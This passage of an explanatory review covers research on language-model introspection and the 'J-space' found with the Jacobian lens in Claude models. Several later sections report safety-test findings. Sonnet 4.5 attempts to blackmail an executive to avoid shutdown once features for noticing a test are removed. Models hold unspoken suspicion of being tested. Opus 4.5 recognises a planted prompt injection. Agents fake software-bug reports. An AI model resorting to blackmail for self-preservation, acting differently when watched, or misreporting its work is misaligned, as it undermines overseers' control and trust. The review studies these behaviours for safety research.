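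Lindsey also told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's vector was more active than when he told them not to think about the word, though it was usually somewhat active then too. In Opus 4.1 this activity faded by the last layer, so the model could represent the word without being about to write it. Lindsey adds that this kind of control may not require introspection.

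### A signal that the answer hides

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, detected an injected concept but almost never reported it. They injected the concept during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. The words of that exchange were fixed in advance, so any trace of the concept had to come from the exchange's stored activations.

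At first the injection seemed to have no effect. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added to the prompt an explanation of how stored activations could carry such information forward, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also looked for the signal inside the model with the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an earlier layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the scores strongly favoured "yes" at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but the last two or three layers weakened this preference. The model also had some information about the concept. When the researchers asked it to pick the concept from a list of nine, the scores near the end of the network were usually right for "death" and "truth" but never for "cats"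 or "bread".

Other results from the study count against the idea that the model needed to learn how introspection works. The same text raised accuracy to 84% when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, compared with 70% when it correctly described the injection. Accuracy also reached 84% with a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, padded with meaningless filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Prompts can therefore bring out the signal, but nobody can yet say why only some of them do.

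*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained decodable at the point where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, whatever the prompt, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### Simpler explanations

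A model could infer an injection by noticing that its own words are odd. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled this out by holding the words fixed. To test the same possibility, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the models' opening "Ok." with an out-of-place word such as "Bread.", without injecting anything, and the models never claimed an injection. The researchers also stopped the injection before the reply began, and Qwen still detected about as many injections.

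An injection could also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. This may be the whole effect in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections in Llama 3.1 8B raised the score for "yes" as much when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when it was asked about an injected thought. Lindsey found no such increase in Opus 4.1, and the larger open models also answered nearly all plain factual questions correctly.

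Lederman and Mahowald then tried questions that resembled the injection prompt more closely. At a setting where Qwen was good at detecting injections, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the actual injection question, so the bias toward yes doesn't explain the whole detection rate, but it probably explains part of it.

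In another control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether a *different* model had received one. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself. At other layers it said yes mainly about itself, which they interpreted in an earlier version of the paper as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell too, and they are now less confident in that interpretation.

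Macar and colleagues have better evidence against the idea that injections work only by pushing activations towards "yes". They took the difference between the vectors for two easily detected concepts and injected it in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections, which couldn't happen if a push towards "yes" were the only mechanism, because the two vectors are opposites.

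They also traced how Gemma detects an injection. One group of features promotes the answer "No" by default. Many other features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress that group. When the researchers set the "No" features back to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. A strong default answer hides most of the signal here, as it did in the small model that answered YES to every logic question.

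The signal seems to carry little information about what the thought is. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Correct names tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, and were much rarer when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then guess, and name the right concept mainly because the continuing injection makes them talk about it. Pearson-Vogel's model did pick some injected concepts from a list, but the injection might have made those names more probable without the model recognising anything.

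This limits what we can conclude about knowledge from the experiment, because a model that can tell that something is unusual, but not what it is, can't reliably report which facts it believes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether models recognise the disturbance as internal. They added trials with no injection, in which they instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose only between an injection and nothing, it often called these trials injections. When it could also choose a manipulated prompt, its answers were close to chance. Gemma 3 27B couldn't tell injections from manipulated prompts either.

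The original detections were still real despite these failures. The prompt in an injection trial is ordinary, so the altered activations must have caused the "yes", and the report is still grounded and internal. But the failures undermine the fourth criterion, because a model that represented the disturbance as its own state should be able to distinguish it from a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude. Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence correctly and also name a word he had injected while they read it, but that requires retrieving two pieces of information, not judging where a disturbance came from. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which also altered activations while keeping the text fixed, is more favourable to the fourth criterion. It concluded that models process information about their internal state and regulate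 its expression before they answer.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate what philosophers call privileged access. You can know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while a friend has to go by what you do and say. This matters for language models because if a second model can predict the first model's states or behaviour from the outside as well as the first model can, the first model's self-reports needn't depend on anything private.

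Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable.

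Song and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access when they tested models on grammar. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the study compared what models said about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences, the same two measures that Hu and Levy had compared. If models had privileged access, each model's judgements should have matched its own probabilities better than those of other models, but they didn't.

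The two findings are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and Song and colleagues did not. Song and colleagues also suggest that the positive finding may be due to similarity, since models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. Lindsey accepts that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but calls this self-modelling because the model doesn't need to examine what it is currently computing.

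Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test about beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for example by saying that France's capital is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured "Paris" and "Rome", sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and asked the models to predict the level after seeing some examples. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a probe only on the initial representations of the two names in the prompt, here "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The probe was right 57% of the time for the true answer and 50% for the false one. So the models could have made their predictions without using their own beliefs.

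### Tests that ask for no report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids self-reports. He borrows a method from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a trial when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. To do well, it should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong, which requires some use of its own confidence.

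Many of the models did this to some extent. Ackerman compared their choices with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. When he instead compared the choices with how spread out each model's answer probabilities had been, the highest correlation was close to 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

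A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks a sense of its own confidence, because some models hardly ever handed a question to a teammate, even one who had always been right. A high score could partly reflect that some questions are hard for all models, which is the problem Ashuach and colleagues found with probes. It would help to check whether one model's confidence predicts another's choices.

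The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the specific answer it would give. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one, without showing it what it had said. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, he compared the results with a version in which he said only that the response had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, though the effect was modest. None of the alternative explanations he tested could account for the effect in the GPT models. The models that did well at this game did not always do well at delegating, so he thinks that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one.

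## Which inner states a model can put into words

In the introspection experiments, researchers placed a state in a model and checked whether the model could report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the internal states that make Anthropic's Claude models more likely to say a particular word, then tested what else those states do. They concluded that a small set of such states supports both what a model can report and much of its silent reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside that set.

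If they are right, a model contains some information that it can put into words and use in flexible reasoning, and other information that can affect its behaviour but that it cannot describe. The model could then know something, in one sense, without being able to express it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it recalls that he played basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives this example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. The model recalls the sport early because it may be useful later, so a method that detects only the model's prediction of the next word could miss it.

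The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for hidden doubt about planted facts, takes later words into account. It works like this:

1. Run the model on 1,000 short passages of ordinary text.
2. For each layer $\ell$, calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one token, $h_{\ell,t}$, would change the final activations at that token and at each later one, $h_{\text{final},t'}$.
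3. Average these effects over all the tokens and passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

4. Multiply any new activation by $J_\ell$, and convert the result into word scores in the same way that the model converts its final activations.

The lens gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. For example, a state that meant "a number comes next" might promote "8" in a sentence about spiders, but it would promote other numbers elsewhere, so the lens wouldn't identify it as the state for "8".

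The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, skips this step and in effect shows what the model would say next. The difference matters when a model is doing two things at once. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. Partway through "crookedly", the last few layers predicted the next token, "edly", but across a range of earlier layers the top word in the Jacobian lens was "orange".

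### A tenth of the activity

Each word has its own pattern of activation at each layer. J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, beyond what random patterns would explain. Its contents are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lens returns mostly noise, and in later layers it shows little except the next token.

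About 25 word patterns are typically active at once, but many are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Much of the activity outside the J-space keeps track of routine details. Among the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations, those furthest from the J-space responded to things like the first digit of a page range in a citation, or the loop variable in code that counts down.

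### Five tests

Neuroscientists distinguish the thoughts people have access to from the brain's other processing. People can report these thoughts, call them up deliberately, reason with them and use them for many purposes. Most of what the brain does happens without them. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space for each of these five properties.

To test whether Sonnet 4.5 could report its internal states, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most probable answers 88% of the time.

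To test deliberate control, they changed only the instructions. They asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting, and the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". The answer reached the lens's top five words in 95% of trials, or 72% when the model also had to concentrate on an unrelated concept. But this control is weaker than those results suggest, because merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it, and "don't think about it" hardly lowered that rate. Calling the concept irrelevant lowered it more.

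In a related test, researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe on the rest of the activations still classified the code as JavaScript. So a concept can be in the J-space without the model taking it to be true. The lens shows what a model could talk about, including things it is only imagining.

The reasoning test resembles the one in which Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the pattern produced the matching answer in 54% of trials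 for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

If a model uses the same internal state for several tasks, editing that state should change its answers on all of them. The researchers replaced the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Failures were most common where the original word had been only weakly active, so the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a way the lens can't read.

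A careful sceptic might ask for evidence that changing one internal state changes everything that depends on it. The France result comes close to this, but the edit changes which country the question is about and leaves the model's beliefs about France unchanged.

The test of the fifth property involves something more like a belief. While the model processed a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages. This mixed behaviour would put the model somewhere between believing and not believing, in Schwitzgebel's sense, that the passage was in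 French.

### What survives without the J-space

The team also removed the ten most active word patterns at every token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. That is an overstatement, because about 25 patterns are usually active and the edit covered only some of the layers.

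The edits impaired some tasks much more than others. With the widest range of layers edited, Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On TriviaQA, where it had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, it did worse than an unedited Haiku 4.5. *Inside-Out* found a similar gap between recognising an answer and producing it. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

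Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that don't depend on the J-space as automatic. They admit that they can't tell in advance which tasks will need it, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as not needing it. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, so the findings about particular tasks are more informative. For example, the model tracks the length of a line of text to determine when to break it. While it did this, no number words appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers didn't affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length, number words appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

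### A suspicion missing from the reply

The lens can also show an assessment that a model leaves out of its answer. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored these results and described other research, which was also invented. When applied in the middle of the results, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently recognised a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it.

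No one edited those states, so the example doesn't show that the suspicion caused the reply. The researchers did make such an edit in a different test, where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They removed patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0. Nanda points out that part of this may have a simpler explanation. The edit may just have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. In that case, some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the silent state would come from the written words.

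### How much follows from the method?

The lens selects states by their effect on the words a model produces, so we would expect those states to affect what it reports. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, whose review appears alongside Nanda's, apply the same reasoning to the finding that later parts of the network respond unusually strongly to J-space patterns. A method that selects states with large effects on later words will also tend to find states with large effects inside the network. Butlin and his co-authors accept that some states are available for both report and reasoning, but they are not yet convinced that these states form a single system.

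To check whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues measured concepts without using the lens. For named concepts, they used the method from Lindsey's concept-injection experiments. For the unstated steps in two-step questions, they averaged the model's activations over several prompts that implied the concept. They then split each result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and made the same swaps with each:

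| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the concept's variation in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. The first column is still partly circular, because the J-space part consists of patterns chosen for making the model say that very word. The second column is better evidence, because the lens selected the "ant" pattern for promoting "ant", which doesn't guarantee that it will produce "6". Swapping the animal also worked earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, whereas both swaps should work at the same layers if the "ant" pattern just contained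 a bit of "6" by accident.

The most direct answer to the circularity objection comes from an experiment on avoiding a word. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implied France without naming it, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. When the researchers removed the "France" pattern from the early part of the J-space, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often, but its ability to name France when asked to was almost unchanged. By construction, this pattern makes the model more likely to say "France" on average, but in this task the model needed it to avoid saying "France".

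The team also predicted that if the states that lead to speech are the ones a model reasons with, then training what it would say when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about honesty when asked to pause and reflect mid-task. They tested it, without any such request, on reports about software bugs that an agent had faked. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same edit left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement. Nanda thinks several theories of how models work could have suggested this training, so its success is not much evidence for this one.

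Nanda and two colleagues also tried to repeat the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps changed the model's reports only weakly, and experiments with several languages worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that the model represents in closely related ways. The evidence for reasoning through the J-space is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

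The lens also misses some concepts that a model can report and reason with, because it has patterns only for single tokens. It can show "black" but not "blackmail". When the researchers used another method to build patterns for longer names, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German, but swapping only the first token of each name did not. Failing to find a concept with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model can't report it.

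### What two neuroscientists find missing

The five properties come from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working in parallel, and that people become aware of information when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They agree that its contents are available for many purposes, as the theory requires, and they see early signs that the model monitors itself. They also compare its limits with those of human introspection. People often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers looks similar, though Dehaene and Naccache say there is still little evidence for this in the J-space.

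Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation concerns ignition, their term for how a faint image in the brain either enters the workspace fully or fades away, with little in between. They wrote in their first draft that nobody had shown this in Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues then tested it. They gave the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the J-space activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they mostly settled on one country or the other. Activations outside the J-space also settled, a little later and less sharply, so this behaviour is not unique to the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

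They list other differences from the brain. The J-space holds 25 words, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although they suspect that those words amount to far fewer separate ideas. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once per token. It can make up for this through its many layers and by rereading what it has written. It also has no body, and no memory of events that outlasts a conversation.

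The contents of the J-space can change quickly within a text. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals were mostly gone from the J-space after a single colour. Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing whether the J-space helps a model carry information across a gap. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, suggested a version in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "river" always ends a sequence that began with "violin". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at this task when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. If these results hold, the J-space helps a model retain information over a short stretch of text, which is much less than a lasting belief requires.

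### Sentences instead of words

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words but not the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a thought about how many legs a spider has or one about eight spiders. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, produce whole sentences. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

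That reward doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the first model wrote "the user is a doctor" whenever a prompt sounded formal. The second model could learn that this phrase means formality and rebuild the activation accurately, but the phrase would mislead anyone reading it. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a greater risk when the two models train together, because the second can adapt to whatever the first invents. They built a version of their own lens that produces lists of short phrases, and kept the second model fixed while training the first. They expect this version to invent less, but it also captures less of the activation.

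The autoencoder and the Jacobian lens often agree. In safety-test transcripts from Opus 4.6, the autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing an unspoken suspicion of being tested. A score based on two words in the Jacobian lens, "fictional" and "simulation", separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUC of 0.853. This agreement gives some support to both methods, but they could share a mistake because they use the same activations.

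The autoencoder and the Jacobian lens gave different results for one transcript. The user wrote in English, at three in the morning, about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and Opus 4.6 replied entirely in Russian. The autoencoder indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing specifically Russian that early, so an automated investigator using it answered that there was no such representation. The benchmark marked this wrong because its answers had come from work with the autoencoder. On that transcript, the investigator scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

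Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may be unreliable. The lens may have missed a state that has no single-word name, or the autoencoder may have invented a detail that would explain the Russian reply. An intervention could help decide between these explanations. If removing the supposed "Russian user" state before the word "vodka" made the model reply in English, the autoencoder's sentence would have described a real state.
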